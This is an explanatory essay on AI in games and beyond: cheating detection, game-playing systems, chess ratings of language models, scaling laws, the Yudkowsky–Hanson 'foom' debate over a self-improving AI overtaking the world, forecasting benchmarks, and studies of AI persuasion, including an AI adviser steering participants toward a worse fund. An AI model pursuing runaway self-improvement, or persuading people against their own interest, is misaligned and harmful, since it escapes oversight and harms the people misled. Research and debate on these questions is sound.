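Evidence of cheating in online games is mostly statistical. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) examines an online player's win against a professional. The player repeatedly chose KataGo's first recommendations, including moves that few people would consider, and reached a 98 per cent chance of winning by move 61 with practically no setbacks. After that, the player's moves became sloppier by KataGo's estimate of the score, which the paper counts as another sign of computer help. It concludes that the player very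 probably used a program.

This kind of detection gets harder as honest players improve. Suppose a professional has an independent 40 per cent chance of matching a program on each move. The chance of ten matches in a row is about 1 in 10,000. If study raises the figure to 60 per cent, the chance rises to about 1 in 165. Investigators therefore need to compare a suspect with players of the same strength and period, and to give most weight to moves that people rarely find.

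False accusations are unavoidable when many players are tested. A test that wrongly flags one honest player in 10,000 would flag 100 in a million honest players. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, and later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he had admitted. Niemann had admitted using engines in online games as a teenager but denied ever doing so in person. When they settled Niemann's lawsuit in 2023, Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence of cheating in their game.

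Poker sites forbid "real-time assistance", which means consulting a solver during a hand. In 2020 one large site, GGPoker, said it had confiscated more than $1 million from accounts that broke this rule. Cheating threatens the business more in poker than in chess, where an amateur who plays a suspected cheat loses some rating points. Poker amateurs who suspect that a table is full of programs will stop depositing money, and professionals earn much of their income from those amateurs.

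### Retirement, participation and income

Losing to a machine can take away a champion's reason for playing. Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo, retired in November 2019 at 36. He told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. AlphaGo had a different effect on Fan Hui, the European champion, who lost to it in private in 2015. Fan said the games had changed how he saw Go, and his world ranking rose sharply afterwards, according to Scientific American.

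Most professionals kept playing. Choi and colleagues report that Shin Jin-seo won about $920,000 in prize money in 2020, and Japan's leading player about $1.18 million. But prize money in Go is not secure. In 2023 the sponsors of the Honinbo, one of Japan's oldest Go titles, cut the winner's prize from 28 million yen to 8.5 million. Newspapers pay for the main Japanese tournaments, and both their circulation and the number of Japanese Go players had been falling long before AlphaGo, so the programs are at most a minor cause of the cut.

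Chess has become far more popular. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025, though many are inactive. Stafford adds that young players and girls in particular have taken up the game, and he uses this growth to argue that superhuman machines need not make a human activity meaningless. The pandemic, online streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* also contributed to the growth, so it shows that chess can thrive alongside strong engines but is much weaker evidence that the engines made it popular.

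Chess's popularity has not increased all of its prize funds. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, less than the $3 million that Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for in 1990, even before adjusting for inflation. Newer events have added prize money, such as the $1.5 million chess tournament at the 2025 Esports World Cup in Riyadh. Poker has also remained popular. The main event of the World Series of Poker drew 9,735 entries in 2025, compared with 8,773 in 2006, at the height of the earlier online poker boom.

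### Why people still pay to watch people

Chess engines play better than Carlsen, but their games don't replace his, because spectators want to know which person will win and care about the effort and nerves involved. Tournament rules also keep programs out, so stronger programs don't increase the number of world champions. Programs play each other at an even higher level, but very few people watch.

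The engines made human chess easier to watch. Broadcasts show a bar with the engine's evaluation, so a beginner can see that a grandmaster has just blundered. The viewer knows something the players don't, which adds suspense when a player thinks for a long time.

Amateurs play to improve or to spend an evening with a friend, and they can still do both even though machines play better. They can also use the machine as a free teacher at any hour.

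The world chess championship survived because audiences pay to watch people compete, but most occupations sell something else, and work that customers buy only for its result lacks this protection. Leading chess players have long employed assistants to analyse openings, and they don't care whether a person or an engine finds a new move if it works. Engines now do most of that calculation, while the assistants choose what to examine and help the player remember it. Engines also removed part of the reason for Go professionals to meet and work out where a game had gone wrong. Similarly, a biologist who needs a protein's shape is content with a prediction if it is accurate enough.

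## Did the advantage spread to other tasks or compound?

A biologist can't use a chess engine to predict the shape of a protein, however strong the engine is. Yet DeepMind produced AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold within a few years of one another, and people often describe its game-playing methods as general. They may mean any of three things:

- A trained system performs a task that it never practised.
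- Researchers take a training method that worked on one task and run it again, from the beginning, on another.
- What a system learned on one task helps it to learn another. This is transfer.

The game programs transferred almost no skill from one task to another. A strong chess player who takes up shogi, by contrast, already knows how to look ahead and how to attack two pieces at once. The programs' developers retrained the same methods on new tasks, often with great success.

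### A new network for every game

AlphaZero's networks for chess, shogi and Go each started from random weights, so training on one game did not help with another. Silver and colleagues report that the shogi network overtook Elmo, the leading shogi program, in less than two hours, and the chess network overtook Stockfish in four hours. The researchers' work did carry over, since they used almost the same settings for all three games. Deep Blue's designers could not have reused their work this way, because so much of their machine consisted of knowledge about chess.

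AlphaZero's successor MuZero learned to search ahead without the rules, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe. It used three functions, which it learned together:

1. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers.
2. The second takes that list and an imagined move, and produces a new list and any points that the move would earn.
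3. The third estimates, from any such list, which moves are promising and how well the game will go.

MuZero searched by applying the second function repeatedly, as if playing on an imaginary board. Training required only that the predicted moves, values and points be accurate, so the lists did not have to describe the pieces or obey the rules. Real games still supplied the results, and the game software supplied the legal moves in the current position.

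MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, and it beat the best previous program in 42 of them. In the median game, its margin over random play was about 20 times a human tester's.

MuZero again used a separate network for each Atari game, whereas a person who has played one shooting game can learn the basics of another in minutes. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. A version trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, scored lower.

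Search also helped less outside board games. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it had far more time to search than in training. In Atari games, its scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because its predictions of the game were less accurate. The method did not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

### From games to algorithms and proofs

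DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to mathematics in AlphaTensor, a 2022 program that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and his method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49.

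The researchers turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple block that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain, so a solution in 47 moves is a correct method that uses 47 multiplications. AlphaTensor found one for 4-by-4 matrices, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1.

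AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced two years later, combines AlphaZero's learning method with a language model already trained on text. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The comparison favors AlphaProof, since it spent up to three days on a problem and the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

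For each new task, somebody had to find a substitute for the rules and the score of a board game.

| System | A move | What determined its effect | The score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | a legal move in the game | the rules, supplied as software | win, draw or loss |
| MuZero | a move or a joystick action | a learned model | the result, or points |
| AlphaTensor | one multiplication | exact algebra | fewer moves |
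| AlphaProof | a step in a proof | Lean | whether Lean accepts the proof |

Finding these substitutes took considerable work. AlphaProof needed many problems to practise on, so DeepMind used another language model to translate about a million of them into Lean. People translated the Olympiad problems by hand. The method spread to tasks that researchers had managed to turn into something like a game.

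Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof also used transfer. Its language model was trained on a large amount of mathematical text before it attempted any proofs, so it did not have to start with random steps.

### Generality from text

The most general AI systems came from language models, not game programs. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, including contracts, recipes, computer code and records of chess games. To predict all of this well, a single network has to pick up skills that are useful in many subjects.

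Developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This stage resembles AlphaZero's self-play, except that the reward comes from these checks instead of the result of a game. The language model also starts with some competence at almost everything people write about, whereas AlphaZero started with random moves.

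The same trained network can therefore draft a letter, correct a program, play chess and handle combinations of tasks that nobody prepared it for, though with very uneven skill.

### How well general models play chess

chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent list, estimates ratings for general models from games against each other and against chess programs of known strength. The table shows some of its ratings from November 2026. "Medium" and "high" refer to how much reasoning a model does before it moves.

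| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |
| GPT-4, from 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

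Ratings on the website Lichess run higher than the World Chess Federation's. The list converts Gemini 4 Carbon's Lichess rating to a Federation rating of about 2,130, the level of a strong club player. The best general model is therefore better at chess than nearly everyone who plays, but a grandmaster would beat it easily and Stockfish would beat it almost every time.

These estimates are rough. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each model play 32 games against eight chess programs. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to the list's figure for it, but GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, nearly 500 points above the list's figure for that model. The median grandmaster was rated 2730 on the same scale.

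Illegal moves may explain part of the disagreement. In chessbenchllm's data, 98.7 per cent of Sol's moves were legal at the first attempt, compared with 99.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If errors are independent, about 41 per cent of games in which Sol makes 40 moves will include at least one illegal attempt, compared with about 11 per cent for Gemini. A test with severe penalties for illegal moves would therefore lower Sol's score much more than Gemini's. The weakest models on the list rank below a program that plays random legal moves.

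General models have improved quickly at chess. According to Chessdom, OpenAI's o3 won an exhibition among leading models in August 2025 with an estimated human rating of 1686. On chessbenchllm's scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) scores 345 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 1963. Kelly (2026), writing for Google in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says the models use pattern recognition to narrow down the moves worth considering, as people do, rather than calculating millions of positions.

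These tests measure what a network can do without a chess engine. A model with access to a computer can download Stockfish and play superhuman chess, so its own chess rating matters little for most practical purposes.

### Does skill at games improve other skills?

The chess ratings are a poor guide to what else a model can do. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct ranks far above GPT-4, which was more capable at most tasks, and about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out almost three years later. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was probably good at continuing written records of chess games, which is a narrow skill. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *ChessArena* that extra chess training brought a small model, Qwen3-8B, close to much larger ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's chess rating without improving it much in other ways.

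Models that are good at one game tend to be good at others. Kelly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings for both chess and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the liars among them. But chess skill didn't necessarily help with Werewolf, since better general training would improve both.

To detect transfer, researchers have to train a model on a game and then test it on something else. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by having it play a three-card form of poker against itself. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose by more than 8 per cent, although it had practised neither. But *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that a related Qwen model got better at mathematics even when its training rewarded answers at random. Some of the gain from poker may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had,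 which almost any such training might do, rather than from transferring skills it learned in the game.

Bhaskar and colleagues built their model, QUEEN, by connecting the neural network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, with its weights unchanged, to a language model with about 3 billion parameters. The language model first learned to answer questions about the board from the chess network's internal signals. It then repeatedly analysed the positions that its best moves would lead to, combined these analyses into a better explanation of the current position, and trained on the result. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster.

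What Leela had learned from chess clearly helped the language model learn the game. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the language model avoided a serious mistake on its first move in only 10 per cent of tactical puzzles. The version connected to Leela did so in 74 per cent at the same stage of training.

QUEEN's advantage carried over less to explaining chess. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the models' explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they used ideas such as forks and pins. QUEEN scored 2.76, below GPT-5.6 Luna at 2.94, even though QUEEN's playing strength was almost 900 points higher. Sol gave its own explanations the highest grade, 3.61, so it may have favoured a style like its own. Still, QUEEN sometimes described patterns that were not on the board, and its training had no good way to correct this.

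### What more computing buys

If self-play kept speeding up its own progress, each increase in strength should take less computing than the one before.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He saved 2,800 versions from various stages of training and rated them using about 700 million games.

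The curve of playing strength against computing had the same shape on every board. At first, more computing made no difference and the network played at random. Then its rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing, until it levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's computing won about two games in three. Jones found no sudden jumps, which might have occurred if a network had learned some key insight.

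A simple model gives nearly the same result. Each player draws one random number for each unit of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three. It is as if training were a search for good strategies, in which more computing means more attempts.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that ratings at Connect Four and Pentago also rose with the logarithm of computing, as long as the network was the right size for the computing budget. Developers can use such a relation to work out in advance how much computing they need to reach a given strength, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out.

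The gain per doubling differs between games and programs. Suppose it is 70 points. Ten doublings then cost 1,024 times as much computing and add 700 points, for an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−700/400)) = 0.98

against the original program.

| Doublings | Computing | Rating gain | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 70 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 32 times | 350 | 0.88 |
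| 10 | 1,024 times | 700 | 0.98 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1,400 | 0.9997 |

The second ten doublings add less than two points per hundred games against the original program, which was already losing almost all of them. But they produce another score of 0.98 against the program after ten doublings. Returns therefore diminish much more sharply for beating a fixed opponent than for staying ahead of a rival that is also improving.

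With a fixed number of chips, each 70-point gain also requires doubling the total training time. A program that has trained for one day needs one more day to gain 70 points, two more days to gain the next 70, and four more to gain the 70 after that. Gaining 700 points takes a total of 1,024 days, or nearly three years. To keep the rating rising at a constant rate, a developer would have to keep doubling the number of chips.

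Harder problems also require more computing. In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. Jones's program took just under three hours to learn perfect play on a 9-by-9 board with one graphics card. If the pattern continued, a 13-by-13 board would take 2,401 times as long (7 × 7 × 7 × 7), or about 300 days.

More computing can make a program stronger either in training or during play. In Jones's experiments, a program given ten times as much training reached the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computing during play. A developer who expects a program to play many games can therefore save computing overall by training it more.

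### Why draws limit the gains in chess

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after about 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. By the end of training it was still only about 100 rating points ahead, because most games between the two programs ended in draws.

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, a player can win only when the opponent makes a losing mistake. Suppose a strong program makes one such mistake in every 20 games. A perfect opponent would win one game and draw 19, scoring 52.5 per cent. That is a lead of only 17 Elo points, and no amount of computing could increase it.

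The limit depends on the starting position. Organisers of computer chess tournaments often choose openings that give one side a clear advantage, so that fewer games end in draws. Go games don't ordinarily end in draws, because the points given to the second player include a half-point. Go ratings can therefore keep rising until the programs approach perfect play, and nobody knows how far away that is.

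### Computers and money

An advantage can keep growing by itself only if it brings in the resources for the next advance. In the example above, each 70-point gain would have to bring in enough to double the computing power, but a higher chess rating brings in nothing unless people reward it.

No game program used its strength to obtain more resources, and nobody built one to do so. DeepMind decided how many chips AlphaZero trained on and when its training would stop. A poker program comes closer, since it could win real money online, but its owner would have to collect the winnings and use them to buy computers. These programs are therefore very weak evidence about what a system would do if it could act in the wider world.

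Multiplying matrices makes up most of the computation in neural networks, so AlphaTensor's search for faster methods could help to build its successors. It found methods for large matrices that ran 10 to 20 per cent faster than standard ones on particular chips. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses general language models to write and improve programs. It sped up one operation used in training Gemini, the family of models it was based on, and so cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

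That is a feedback loop, but one cycle had little effect. At 70 rating points per doubling of computing, a 1 per cent increase adds about one point. The loop would become important if such improvements came often or made training many times more efficient. The game programs can't show whether that will happen, because they never worked on their own design.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

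In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson held a long public debate about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky thought one system might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected gradual progress spread over many companies. They resumed the debate in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

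Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge about each field, and many specialised parts from different companies. But AlphaGo Zero had played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go, and a single laboratory had built it from a few simple parts. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to being far better than them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

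Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. A critic could object that most fields depend on facts people have gathered over centuries, but would then have to assume that AI could not absorb those facts quickly, an assumption he considered dangerous.

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had several simple tools that beat people at scattered tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software still combined many tools in complicated ways, and Hanson saw no reason to think that one more tool, or even the last one needed, would put its owner ahead of everyone else. He had estimated that broad human-level AI might take centuries at past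 rates of progress.

Hanson described AlphaGo Zero itself more accurately. Its method remained a tool for problems with clear rules and scores, and researchers had to adapt it to each new one. DeepMind also soon lost its lead in Go. By 2018 other developers had reproduced the approach in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which anyone could download.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about where AI was heading, and Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long. Language models use a fairly simple design, and a single network now does work that once required many specialised programs. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of its argument also fits GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, which used a standard design and a lot of computing to beat more specialised systems. These models also absorbed a large part of recorded human knowledge within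 months of training, something Yudkowsky's imagined critic had to assume was impossible.

Language models, however, got their breadth from human examples, which AlphaGo Zero did better without. To that extent Hanson was right that accumulated knowledge matters, but he was wrong to expect that it would have to enter AI through many separate components.

Events have so far favoured Hanson's view of how suddenly AI would advance. General models improved over several years as companies spent more on computing, and several companies now have models of similar ability. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Hanson said that large, isolated innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. The design behind language models may be such an innovation, but most of the progress since then has come from scaling and refining it.

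Yudkowsky has since said that general systems needed even less complexity than he had argued. He added that this makes it more plausible that AI will spend some time at a capable level short of superintelligence, because more computing power can make such systems strong before they can improve themselves. A rapid rise to superintelligence through self-improvement ("foom") could still follow if AI systems take over the work of designing better ones. Neither AlphaGo Zero nor the progress of language models so far rules that out.

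## Are most real-world tasks like chess?

Programs have far surpassed the best human players of chess and Go. If most other work leaves as much room for improvement on the best human performance, AI systems that become good at it could far outperform people. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks leave that much room, and they argue in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence.

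### Why games might mislead

Their argument has three steps:

1. People's most important handicap against machines is that they are slow. This is why machines win at chess by so much, and why a person paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than accept its moves.
2. Most work does not call for fast calculation or quick reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole.
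3. In many other areas chance decides part of the outcome. Even someone who used all the available information perfectly would make some errors, and trained people are already close to this *irreducible error*.

The third step does not follow from the first two. People may be far from the best possible performance even at a task that doesn't require speed, so the claim that they are near the limit needs its own evidence.

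In the lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds: computational, as in chess; intrinsic, as in writing; and knowledge, as in medical research. The slides give little more than these examples, but the idea is easy to fill in. A chess position contains everything needed to find the best move, but people can't calculate far enough to find it. In writing, there may be no fact about which of two excellent essays is better. In medicine, nobody knows whether a new drug works until doctors have tried it on patients. Faster calculation helps directly only with the first kind, and Narayanan claims that most tasks are not like chess.

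In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could prove this wrong if they fail. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They chose these areas because they figure in prominent hopes and fears about AI.

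### Irreducible error in numbers

A common measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the probability that the forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, then

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error. The second is the forecaster's own error, which disappears when the forecast is exactly right.

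If many events each have a true chance of 0.7, perfect forecasts score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, and forecasts of 0.6 score 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Somebody who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Being ten percentage points out on every question therefore barely worsens the score, and no forecaster with the same information, however intelligent, could expect to score better than 0.21.

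Better information improves the best possible score. Suppose new opinion polls split the events into two equal groups, one with a chance of 0.9 and the other with a chance of 0.5. Perfect forecasts now score 0.09 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.17. Someone who has the polls but is ten points out on every question scores 0.18, which still beats the 0.21 that a perfect forecaster would score without them.

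The limit therefore depends on the information available. Trained people may make nearly perfect use of what they have read and still do worse than a machine that has read more.

Small differences in accuracy also take a long time to detect. For the events above, the forecaster who always says 0.7 needs about 340 questions before the expected lead over the one who says 0.6 is twice its standard error. The forecaster with the polls needs only about 70 to reach that threshold against the one who always says 0.7.

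### Does the limit lie at the human level?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. His example is forecasting, where the best performance so far has repeatedly turned out not to be the limit. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified *superforecasters*, who consistently predict events better than others do, and the forecasting website Metaculus has found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Alexander makes the same argument about persuasion, since somebody who had met only the people of one village would not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Steve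 Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

He adds that evolution put no particular pressure on early humans to forecast as accurately as possible. But he concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

They answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They count people's tools, training and data as part of human ability, so what evolution favoured is irrelevant to their argument. They also agree that the irreducible error of forecasting is not fixed, since better polling makes better forecasts possible. But they claim that forecasting takes fairly little computation, so a trained team with simple software can get almost everything out of the available information, and a machine can't do much better by calculating more.

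This answers the argument from evolution, but much depends on which tools count. If people may consult the strongest AI forecaster, they can always match it by copying its answers, and we would learn nothing from the tie about what they contribute. The original prediction mentions only "simple automated tools", so it does test what people contribute.

### AI against the best forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A one-sided test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for entries from xAI and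 Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction websites and generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median on the website questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. On the data questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The institute says its results are more consistent with matching the superforecasters than with beating them, because many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

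*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute compares them with newer AI forecasts by statistical extrapolation, which it admits becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone. Teams do better than individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

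Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy prediction markets. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but its main example is weak evidence. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent and the market price implied a chance in the low 90s, which is a difference of less than 0.01 in the Brier score for a single event.

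Metaculus runs a test that avoids both outdated human forecasts and copying. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season, and the organisers hide the professionals' answers from the bots. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

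| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Metaculus based the spring result on 99 questions and gives a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were closer on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer lead of 0.26 points. That implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either side could really be ahead by as much as 6 points, but a gap like the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

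The best individual people were still ahead of the best individual bots in the summer, when professionals took the top four places. Professionals held six of the top ten places that summer, down from nine in the spring.

### What would refute the prediction?

Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. If bots and people are both near the irreducible error, their scores should end up close together. But the scores would also be close if the bots were in the process of overtaking people, and the margins of error over two seasons are too wide to tell which is happening.

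A clear and repeated win for the bots over a team of trained people with simple tools would refute the prediction, because it would show that the people's remaining errors could have been reduced. The win would have to include political questions, since the prediction concerned geopolitical events and the Metaculus questions also cover matters such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave unclear how large a lead counts as meaningful. They mention that the prediction might need to allow for people's poor calibration, which means being too sure or not sure enough.

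In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) thinks the decisive moment has arrived. One founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believes them. Even if both are right, founders whose programs lost money are less likely to talk about it. Profits also show an advantage over other traders, not over a team of trained forecasters.

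Alexander also asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent. The first system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. The three forecasts are similar, but that does not show that any of them is right.

### Perhaps forecasting is the exception

AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting but rejects what they infer from it. It compares most predictions to predicting next month's weather. Its author had earlier helped compare prediction markets with polls and basic statistical models on American football, baseball and box-office takings, and the markets were only very slightly better. On this view, AI might therefore become slightly superhuman at forecasting but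 wildly superhuman at most other things, and chess, mathematics and programming are early signs of that.

The post compares the forecasting test to asking whether AI can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. We would learn nothing about a machine's other abilities from its failure to win.

The Brier example supports this argument. When every event has a chance of 0.7, perfect forecasts score only 0.04 better than answering 0.5 every time, so a superintelligence and a sensible amateur would get similar scores. A task with so little room for improvement can't show how much better than people a machine would be at designing a drug or an engine. If the bots never become much better than people at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting but will still need evidence about other work.

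Forecasting is still a relevant test, because anyone who wants to outmanoeuvre governments or companies has to predict what they will do. If elections and wars are as unpredictable as next month's weather, greater intelligence will help less with such plans than it does in chess. Both sides reason from examples. *AGI Friday* doesn't count real-world tasks to show that most leave more room for improvement than forecasting, nor do Narayanan and Kapoor to show that most leave less. The post tentatively accepts that persuasion is a meaningful test.

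### Persuading people when it costs them something

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tests of AI persuasion usually require little of their subjects. In the study they discuss, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others donated a £20 bonus to charity, something people often do willingly.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three of their four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion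 compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said in their own conversations. This did not significantly improve their results. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting the policy, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

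These results show that AI is more persuasive than very good human persuaders in short text conversations with strangers. They do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people lose nothing by reporting a new opinion in a survey. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

In the fourth experiment, subjects talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The money was real, but nobody could lose more than £1, and a person who has come to care about a charity is not clearly acting against their own interest by giving to it.

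*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closer to the prediction. Participants chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary share index but charged different fees. For any given investment, one fund paid more than the other however the index moved, so choosing the worse one was a mistake. In some groups, an adviser tried to steer the participant towards the worse fund.

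| Adviser promoting the worse fund | Participants who still chose the better one |
|---|---|
| No adviser | 63.7% |
| Ordinary person, paid a commission | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser, paid a commission | 38.4% |
| AI chatbot | 34.8% |

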